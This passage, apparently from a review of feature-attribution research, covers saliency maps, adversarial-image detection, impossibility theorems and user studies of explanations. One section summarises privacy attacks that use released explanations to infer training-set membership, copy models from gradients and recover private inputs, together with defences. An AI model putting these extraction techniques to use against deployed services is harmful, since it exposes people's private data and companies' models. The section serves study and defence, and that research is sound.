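If a developer already suspects a particular signal, an average may be enough. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) added a ball to every cat photograph and to none of the dogs. They trained two types of network on these pictures, and removing the balls lowered accuracy by 17 and 25 points. The ball's area received about 5 to 10 per cent of the importance in the maps for networks trained without balls, and as much as 30 to 80 per cent for those trained with them, depending on the network and method. Clark and colleagues found no such large difference for watermarks,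 perhaps because a ball is a separate object that never overlapped the cat. To make this comparison, a developer needs to know where the signal is and have a network that doesn't use it.

### Detecting altered images

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses attributions to detect adversarial examples. The basic method masks each pixel in turn and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. These drops usually vary more from pixel to pixel in an adversarial image than in a normal one. The researchers suspect that attacks push images into regions where the classifier's answer is unstable.

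The interquartile range measures the spread of the scores. It is the width of the interval that contains the middle half of them. If a quarter of the scores are below −0.01 and a quarter are above 0.02, the range is 0.03. This measure fails when an attacker makes the classifier very confident in the wrong answer, so the full method also measures how much each pixel affects individual units in the middle of the network. A simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 altered and 1,000 normal images, combines the results.

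The table shows how well the full method detected images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that makes the classifier mislabel the image. ResNet and DenseNet are types of neural network used on images, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Data and network | Overall score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Detected, with 1% false alarms | Detected, with 10% false alarms |
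|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.000 | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 88% |

The overall scores were higher than those of three other detectors in most comparisons, but they obscure large differences in practical value. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate will flag about 100 normal images for every altered one. At a 1 per cent rate, the detector in the last row misses nearly every attack. The attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to keep the spread of the attribution scores low.

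It isn't clear that only machines can read the signal. Yang and colleagues say that people can see the difference in their examples, which show the maps of the original and altered images together. Someone checking a suspicious image would have no original to compare it with, and the accuracy figures are only for programs.

### What released explanations give away

Exact scores can help an attacker too. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to find out whether a record was in a model's training data, copy the model, or recover private inputs.

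Membership in a training set can be sensitive. If a model learned only from patients with a certain disease, anyone in the training data has that disease. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, assumed an attacker who has a person's record and can obtain the model's prediction and explanation for it. With gradient explanations, the attacker could tell whether the record was in the training data better than by guessing, both for shopping records with 600 features and for hospital records with 6,170.

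Gradients can reveal whether a record was in the training data because models are often more certain about records they trained on, so their output changes less when a feature changes. For a model that has one feature with a weight of 1 and uses the logistic curve to produce a probability p, the gradient is p(1 − p). At 60 per cent confidence it is 0.24, but at 99 per cent it is about 0.01. How much the attribution scores vary across features was nearly as informative about membership as the full list of scores.

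The attack failed on two datasets with few features, where the models were about as accurate on new records as on their training data. It also failed on photographs, because gradients vary too much from one image to another. It did no better than guessing when it used SmoothGrad explanations. Combining the explanation with the prediction or the model's loss worked no better than using only the most informative one, so the explanation may have added little for an attacker who could already see the model's confidence.

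Later attacks are stronger. Oksuz and colleagues report an attack that uses explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter, with overall scores of 0.915 to 0.931 on CIFAR-100. When it wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of non-members as members, it identifies 2.2 to 3.7 per cent of members. A version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

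A company can also reveal a secret model through its explanations. For the linear classifier 3a − 2b + 0.5c, the gradient is (3, −2, 0.5), which is the model's full list of weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) shows that a single gradient is enough to learn a linear model. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the number of gradients needed to copy a network with one hidden layer of h units grows only as h log h. With class labels alone, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as h times the number of input features. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the copy reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradients, while reaching the same accuracy from labels took 1,000 of them. The attacker needed only to choose inputs and receive the outputs and gradients.

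The reduction was about tenfold for larger networks. Another attack in the review reached 81 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million, though 2.5 million is still a very large number.

An explanation can even expose the input it describes. In the earlier SHAP example with means of 1, 1 and 2, b had a score of −2 and a weight of −2. Dividing the score by the weight shows that b was 1 above its mean of 1, so its value was 2. Anyone who knows the weights and means can recover the whole input this way.

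Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, similarly recovered private features from approximate scores produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. They assumed an attacker who could query the service and had obtained another customer's explanation. One version of the attack also used a separate dataset. The other used no background knowledge but still recovered most of the private features. Features that had more influence on the model's output were easier to recover, and the customer's record didn't need to be in the training data.

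Attribution maps for images preserve a picture's layout, which helps a program reconstruct it. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, trained networks to do this and got significantly better reconstructions than from predictions alone. Their attacker had stolen or intercepted someone's prediction and explanation, could query the model, and had other images for training. Reconstruction also improved for models that released no explanations, because the attacker could generate maps from a substitute model.

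### Which defences work?

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the trained model. An explanation computed only from such a model keeps the guarantee, because further processing can't add information about the training records. The guarantee doesn't protect a new customer's input or keep the model secret. In one study in the review, practical settings for differential privacy weakened membership attacks but substantially damaged both accuracy and the quality of the explanations.

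Developers can also alter explanations before releasing them. *DeepLeak* (Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 explanation methods that found up to 74.9 per cent more membership leakage than earlier attacks had. Limiting large scores, hiding some scores and adding noise reduced the leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3 per cent on average. Those figures apply only to membership attacks. In a different study, altering explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point.

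Protecting the predictions is not enough if the explanations remain exact. Attacks based on explanations still had overall scores of 0.872 to 0.885 against one defence that disguises a model's confidence. Removing explanations from a service may not be enough either, since an attacker can generate them from predictions with a method such as LIME. For stored explanations, the review recommends ordinary measures such as encryption, restricted access and limits on how long a company keeps them.

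According to the review, an explanation may help a person while leaving out the numerical detail that an attack needs. These results therefore don't mean that the explanations people find most useful are always the most dangerous.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

Neither a person nor software can extract an answer that the scores don't contain. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores can lack the answer to how the output would change if one feature moved slightly and the others stayed the same. This is a common question, which a loan applicant might ask about their credit score or a developer might ask about a watermark on an X-ray.

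The theorems cover attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, which may be an average. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its function would get by itself.

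Three models with a single feature show the problem. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Change per unit from 0 to 1 | Change per unit above 1 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution at 2 | Output at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | +3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Because there is only one feature, completeness makes its score equal to the output at 2 minus the output at 0. Models A and B both get a score of 2, but increasing the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. Model C gets a score of 0, although its output rises just as quickly as A's when the feature increases.

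The general proof uses the same freedom. The score depends partly on how the model behaves far from the input, so changing the model there can give the feature any score without changing the behaviour nearby. For any rule that uses the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls, there is therefore a rising model and a falling model with the same scores. If the rule answers "falling" with probability r for those scores, it is right with probability r for the falling model and 1 − r for the rising one. The two probabilities add up to 1, so in the worst case

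$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rising}) + P(\text{correct} \mid \text{falling}) \le 1$$

A coin toss is right with probability ½ in each case, which reaches this limit. More computing power, practice or a clearer display can't help a reader do better, because the scores are the same for both models.

The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously, that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest, and that the possible models include ones that bend like B. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

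### How far does the limit extend?

The theorem describes the worst case. A reader who knows that models like A are much more common than models like B can do better than guessing. On the furniture question, an ideal reader could do slightly better with SHAP because the range of turning points was known.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases, using models of the form axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn at random from a bell curve. For the input 1 and a certain range of baselines, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs in 25 to 50 per cent of cases.

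They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. But the image tests changed one pixel at a time, whereas someone looking at a heatmap usually wants to know about a whole region.

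The theorem doesn't apply if the model is linear, because standard methods then recover its behaviour exactly. It also doesn't cover methods without completeness, such as the gradient, which always gives the correct effect of a small enough change. The gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. Gradients are also very useful for copying models because they are accurate for small changes.

The theorem doesn't affect other questions. Completeness lets people predict a model's output by adding up signed SHAP scores, and SHAP helped both people and programs detect faulty training data. The theorem also assumes that the reader has the attribution for only one input. At an input of 2.5, the scores for models A and B are 2.5 and 1.5, so comparing them with the scores at 2 shows which model's output is rising. SpRAy also uses many maps, so the theorem doesn't rule out what it finds.

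Retraining a model creates a different limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features largely repeat one another. For example, if two columns in a table are identical, one trained model may use the first and another the second. A faithful ranking must then differ between the models, even if they always make the same predictions.

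Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering questions about small changes by running the model on altered inputs instead of relying on attributions. They prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of change in the input, and a developer wants to know whether it ever changes by more than 0.01 when one feature increases by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random trials would detect such a change at least 92 per cent of the time, without false alarms. A detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 trials for ten pixels that can all change at once.

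## How should explanations be made and used, given the difference?

Running a model on altered inputs can answer questions about how small input changes affect its output, without any attribution. For other questions, somebody has to choose an explanation, decide who will see it and find out whether it helps them.

### Screening with a program

Developers can use SimEvals as a cheap first step before a user study and drop any explanation that doesn't improve the program's answers. On the furniture question, this would have saved the cost of testing SHAP on people.

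A negative result depends on the program used in the test, though. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, highlights from integrated gradients helped a student network learn to imitate a classifier of film reviews. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with different networks, in which the highlights lowered agreement with the classifier from 83.4 to 81.8 per cent after training on 1,000 reviews. A developer who had run only the second test might have rejected integrated gradients, even though the method passes the first.

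One safeguard is to plant a known signal in the explanation, for example by raising one score slightly whenever the correct answer is "yes". If the program can't find the planted signal, its failure to find useful information in the real explanation is weak evidence that it contains none. The number of test questions also matters. With 400 questions and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so a score of 52 per cent doesn't rule out a modest amount of useful information.

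When the program succeeds, the developer has to find out how. It may have read a code in the choice of features, which an evaluator trained on random masks can help detect, or copied a prediction printed beside the scores. Even if it used neither shortcut, its success doesn't show that people will succeed too. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that automatic measures of map quality typically disagree with the results of user studies. Those measures mostly assess faithfulness or overlap with the areas people would choose, so the review doesn't directly test screening. The direct evidence is the agreement between programs and people in the SimEvals study, which covers only three questions. That evidence justifies using a program to discard explanations, but not to choose the best of those that remain.

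### Optimising explanations for a learner

If a program can test explanations, it can also help to improve them. In the method of Fernandes and colleagues, a teacher (the model being explained) stays fixed while two other parts learn:

1. An explainer highlights parts of the input for each of the teacher's answers.
2. A student network adjusts its weights to match both the answers and the highlights.
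3. The student predicts the teacher's answers to other examples without highlights.
4. The explainer changes in whatever direction would have made those predictions better, and the cycle repeats.

The explainer is simple. The language model in the film-review test has 48 attention heads, each of which weights the words of a review in its own way. The explainer combines them:

$$E(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{48} \lambda_h\, s_h(x)\right)$$

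Here s_h(x) is the list of scores that head h gives to the words of x, and softmax converts the combined scores to positive numbers that add up to 1. Training finds only the 48 values of λ, which are the same for every review, and sets most of them to zero.

The table shows how often students agreed with the teacher after training on different numbers of reviews.

| Highlights during training | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
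|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Average of all heads | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Learned combination | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

A student model trained on 500 reviews with learned highlights did better than one trained on 2,000 reviews without highlights. The gain was much smaller for photographs, where agreement rose from 84.0 to 85.4 per cent with 4,500 training images. When the task was judging translation quality, a plain gradient method did slightly better than the learned one on the largest training set. The student models were trained to match their own attention to each explanation, which may have disadvantaged the gradient methods.

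Fernandes and colleagues checked only whether these explanations resembled human ones, and nobody measured whether people learned anything from them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the learned highlights scored 0.73 for agreement with words that people had marked as reasons, against 0.68 for the average of all heads and 0.53 for integrated gradients. For photographs, three volunteers ranked the maps by similarity to how they would explain the decision themselves, and the learned maps came first. This resemblance makes an explanation pleasant to read, but it could also make a wrong prediction look well founded.

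Optimising explanations for a program also risks turning them into a code for the label. According to Fernandes and colleagues, an earlier method that trained explanations directly for simulatability sometimes learned to select only punctuation or very common words, which leaked the label. Removing the highlights before the test makes such a code less useful, and using the same 48 values for every review leaves little room for one, but neither measure is guaranteed to prevent it.

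### Choosing features and models that people can follow

Another approach changes the model so that people have less to misunderstand. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two tables of data, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about signs of smoking. The rating scale covers what a feature means, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. For each table, the researchers picked the ten most predictive features, kept the five that people understood best, and trained a model on those.

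Accuracy changed little, ranging from 1.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher than that of models trained on the five most predictive features. On a scale from 1 (easiest to understand) to 5 (hardest), the average difficulty of the features fell by 0.30 to 0.36. Because the selection took place before training, the model doesn't use the difficult features. But leaving them out of an explanation of an existing model would hide part of what the model used.

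The ratings came from only 54 people, who weren't necessarily likely users of such a model. The hardest feature in the smoking data was hearing in the left ear. The researchers suspect that people didn't know the measurement scale, since everyone knows what hearing is. The finished sentences could also be awkward. One explained a prediction about a customer partly by a contract type the customer didn't have. Rossberg and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether users benefit. Participants in the furniture pilot knew what length was and still misread its score, so familiar features won't prevent every mistake.

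Even for images, which have no list of named features to choose from, training can push a network towards the evidence that people use. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 ImageNet networks with data on where people look for evidence in a picture and how they use it. The more accurate networks tended to resemble people less. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which revisits this work, reports the same trade-off in three datasets. The researchers' training routine, the neural harmonizer, made networks both more accurate and more like people.

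Those results measure accuracy and resemblance, but they don't show that seeing a harmonised network's maps helped anyone predict its answers or catch its mistakes. A network may use a dog's ear, as people do, but respond to a texture there that nobody notices. Harmonising might also remove a network's advantage in fields where that advantage comes from patterns people can't see. And if training rewards human-like maps, a sensible-looking map becomes weaker evidence that the network's reasoning is sound.

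User studies give better support for adding concepts to a map, so that it shows what the network found as well as where. People did better with maps and concepts together than with maps alone in every study in Müller's review that compared the two. These studies include the TCAV and CRAFT experiments described earlier. But about half of the publications in the review used their user study to support a new technical method, so developers were often testing their own methods.

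### What 68 user studies found

Müller's review also shows when plain maps are worth using. Of the 68 studies, 47 compared people who had saliency maps with people who had no explanation. The maps helped in 26 of these studies, did harm in 14 and had no effect in 33. These counts total more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. They also don't measure the size of any effect, and only about half of all the studies reported a statistical analysis.

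The kind of task explained more than the choice of attribution method did:

| What people had to do | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Find a bias or fault in a model | The most consistent benefits, with some serious misreadings |
| Learn how a model correctly separates similar classes | Helped in both studies |
| Understand why a model confuses similar classes | Did not help |
| Work out which image features affect a model's performance | Mixed |
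| Classify an image, easy or hard | No convincing benefit |
| Learn to tell categories apart, with maps as feedback | Helped in both studies |
| Choose a chess move | One method helped and two did harm |

The first four tasks are about the model, and the rest are about the image or the position on the board. In tasks about the model, maps usually helped more when the model was wrong, because they could show that it had used the wrong part of the picture. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the model was right. Someone diagnosing a disease or naming a bird can't know in advance whether the model is right.

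This table includes some of the experiments from earlier sections, so it isn't independent of them. For example, Colin and colleagues' leaf task is one of the two studies in the second row, and Shen and Huang's experiment contributes to the third. The review covers a wider range of studies, but most of their participants were laypeople. Only about 9 per cent of the studies tested experts in the subject of the images.

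Müller proposes that saliency maps help when the information people lack is a location. This fits older research on visual inspection, in which correctly marking a target's location consistently helped people find it. The review excluded recent target-detection studies with saliency maps because they could not separate the benefit of the map from that of the prediction.

### When can an explanation reveal a mistake?

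Suppose a network calls an animal a wolf and the map highlights snow. The map describes only what the network did. A viewer may suspect an error, but only because they already know that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turn this observation into a theorem. Let Y be the correct answer for an input x, let g be the model and let E be an explanation computed only from g and x. Then

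$$P(Y \mid x, g, E) = P(Y \mid x, g)$$

Guo and colleagues proved the same kind of limit for an ideal reader. An explanation can help people guess a prediction they haven't seen. But once they have seen the prediction, the explanation can't help them judge whether it is right unless they know something about the task. Without such knowledge, the best policy is to accept every prediction.

Their example is an alien sorting news articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this word with sport, but cannot tell whether the connection is correct. Developers looking for faults usually know the right answers, which would explain why maps work best for that purpose.

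The equation describes a reader who knows the model completely. A real user who sees only the answer "high income" doesn't know whether the model gave it a probability of 51 or 99 per cent. Signed scores that add up to the output can reveal this, which would help a user who knows that the model's confident answers are more often right, although printing the probability would be simpler.

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers made up the model's predictions and explanations. People relied on the model more when they could not apply their own knowledge. They agreed with it 71 per cent of the time when the two features were labelled only "A" and "B", compared with 54 per cent when the features were named.

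Seventy of the people who saw the real labels believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with 91 per cent of predictions when the explanation fitted these beliefs, and with 84 per cent of the same predictions when it contradicted them. When the prediction went against their beliefs, agreement fell to 25 per cent or less, so the prediction affected agreement far more than the explanation did. The experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, and the researchers don't present it as a direct test of the theorem.

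People's knowledge can also be wrong. In a collection of reviews of Chicago hotels, the word "Chicago" is a useful sign of deception, because people who invent a review tend to name the city rather than a particular street. Someone who sees "Chicago" highlighted may reasonably think the model has made a mistake and reject a correct prediction. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest adding information about errors, such as how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important word. This gets around the theorem because an error rate depends on the correct answers as well as the model.

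### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer. They judge success by complementary performance, meaning that the person and the model together do better than either does alone.

A person deciding whether a maze has a route to the exit may need a long time to search for one. If a model highlights a path, the person can trace it with a finger and easily see whether it crosses a wall, although a broken path doesn't prove that no other route exists. Highlights can also make a factual answer easy to check when they mark the sentence in a trusted source that contains it. Highlighted words in a film review don't let a person check the model's verdict in this way, because they show what influenced the verdict, not whether it is correct.

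Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies on complementary performance, which is when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In 21, the team did not achieve this, and none of the explanations let people verify the answer. In three, the team achieved it both with and without explanations. In the other five, the team achieved it with explanations that let people verify the answer.

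The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were verifiable, and the successful studies differed from the others in their tasks. Their standard for success is also demanding. They list the study of deceptive hotel reviews as a failure because people working with the model did no better than the model alone, even though heatmaps raised people's accuracy. Their claim covers decisions about individual cases and leaves open whether explanations help with debugging or auditing.

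*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) may be an exception. In the study, 26 people judged either income from census data or occupation from a short biography. Each person answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with a model's predictions, 10 of which were correct. For half of the questions they also saw LIME scores, and for the other half they saw the two most similar training cases with their correct answers.

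LIME scores did not improve people's decisions, and they led people to follow more of the wrong predictions. When shown similar cases, people did better than they had alone and better than the model. Just copying the answers to those cases would have given an accuracy of only 60 to 63 per cent, so people must have done more than that. Similar cases helped even though they don't verify anything, so strict verification may not be necessary. The result fits the theorem of Chen, Feng and colleagues, because the correct answers for similar cases contain information about the task that doesn't come from the model. However, the study was small, and most of its participants had experience with machine learning.

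One participant in this study, thinking aloud, complained that highlighting on top of a biography made them "think less". When the explanation showed similar cases instead, they found it easier to read the biography first and form an opinion. A designer could therefore show the input by itself before adding the highlights. Chen, Liao and colleagues mention earlier work in which slowing people down improved their use of a model's advice, though they liked the system less.

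### Reading a medical image

How useful an explanation is depends on the person's job. In medicine, the same attribution map may help an auditor decide whether the software relies on the right evidence but not help a radiologist decide whether a patient is ill.

In Müller's review, saliency maps usually didn't help medical experts classify images for diagnosis. In a 2023 study by Jungmann and colleagues, maps alone did not improve diagnoses, but maps shown with the model's prediction and confidence did. Most of that improvement may have come from the prediction.

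A 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues found that maps helped doctors when the disease was present but made them less accurate when it was absent, because the maps led them to diagnose disease in normal images. The balance between these two effects depends on how common the disease is. In a screening programme for 1,000 people, 50 of whom are ill, if maps raised both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by 4 percentage points, doctors would find 2 more patients and wrongly flag 38 more healthy people.

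The usual way of drawing a map may contribute to such false alarms. If software divides every map by its largest score, scores of 0.02 and 0.01 look the same as scores of 2 and 1. A normal image will then have a bright spot somewhere, which a doctor may mistake for a finding. A fixed colour scale, with the model's confidence printed beside it, would at least show when there is little to see. This remedy follows from the arithmetic but would need to be tested with doctors.

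The display matters in other ways too. In another study from the review, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) tested radiologists looking for bone fractures. The more experienced radiologists benefited from finely detailed maps. The less experienced ones did better with ordinary heatmap colours than with a red and blue scheme that indicated whether a fracture was present.

Fractures are also a promising case for verification because a radiologist can look at the highlighted piece of bone and see whether it is broken. Many predictions can't be checked this way. For example, when networks predicted race from chest X-rays, their maps gave radiologists no particular place to check.

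The maps are better suited to an auditor's questions, such as whether a network that detects pneumonia relies on hospital tags. A highlighted tag is still only a reason to investigate, because the maps of normal networks highlighted tags too. The auditor can cover the tag, or move it to images from healthy patients, and see whether the predictions change. A hospital buying such software could reasonably ask for these test results before asking for heatmaps on the doctors' screens.

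### When a program should read the scores

Questions that depend on exact values or on comparing thousands of heatmaps are poorly suited to human reading. A program can analyze the heatmaps instead, for example by clustering them, and report the results to a person.

Experts also have reasons to want this help. In one study in Müller's review, experienced AI developers looked at a few maps, found an apparent fault and stopped searching for others. In another, they could not tell whether a problem they had found affected the whole dataset, which a program can check by counting how often the problem occurs.

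A machine that reads attribution explanations should report findings a person can check, not just an anomaly score of 0.87. To take an invented example, it might report that a network gave unusual importance to the lower left corner in 190 of 1,000 horse photographs, that covering this corner changed the answer in 150 of them, and that covering an equal area elsewhere changed it in 12. A person could then open the photographs, see a line of text in the corner and decide whether it belongs there.

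Someone then has to check the program that reads the attributions, first by comparing it with one that gets only the input, the prediction and the model's confidence. If the simpler program does at least as well, as happened with the mislabelled dog photographs, the attributions only add complexity. The attribution reader should also be tested on models it has never seen, since it may have learned a quirk of one network, and its false alarms should be counted on data where the problem is as common as it is in practice. If the attributions came from a model trained together with a selector, or if they used the true label, the program may simply be reading the answer from them.

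For a decision about one person, such as a loan or a diagnosis, a program's summary of the scores still describes only the model, so it has the same limits as the scores for judging whether the model is right.

### Have attributions been useful in practice?

Some researchers doubt that feature attributions are worth the trouble. They argue that attributions show only which parts of particular inputs a model attended to, so they can't support conclusions about very different inputs. To learn how a model behaves on familiar inputs, engineers could run it on a test set and see which examples produce which answers. Hundreds of papers propose or refine attribution methods, but it is hard to find cases where one of these methods taught engineers something new about a model.

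A 2023 benchmark seems to support these doubts. Researchers trained networks to respond to small planted patterns, then measured how far the maps from 16 methods differed from a perfect map of the pattern. Most methods usually did better than a simple edge detector, but only one consistently did better than a blank map.

The blank map is an odd baseline, however. If a pattern covers 4 per cent of an image, a blank map has an average error of 0.04 per pixel. A map that gives the pattern a score of 1 and every other pixel 0.05 has an error of 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. It does worse than the blank map, although anyone could see the pattern in it. Still, doing worse than a blank map doesn't count in a map's favour, because even a map with a single correct pixel and nothing else would do better.

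People have used attributions successfully in some documented cases. Clustered heatmaps exposed the classifier that recognised aeroplanes by the blue padding around the photographs. A test set would not easily have revealed this, because its photographs had the same padding. In Müller's review, professional developers described using maps to form and test ideas about what a model relied on. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues used attributions on the words of a text to help people write inputs that a language classifier would get wrong. The method worked, but it took a lot of human effort and found only inputs close to an existing example.

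The critics' most useful challenge is to compare attributions with looking at examples. For decisions about individual cases, the small study by Chen, Liao and colleagues favours examples. Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers suggests that attributions are better for finding faults, since people who had not been warned rated the faulty model lower when they saw SmoothGrad maps but not when they saw influential training images. Neither study tested the alternative the critics have in mind, which is giving people time to explore a test set. A fairer trial would give two groups of developers the same model with several planted faults and the same number of hours, give only one group the maps, and count the faults each group finds and confirms.
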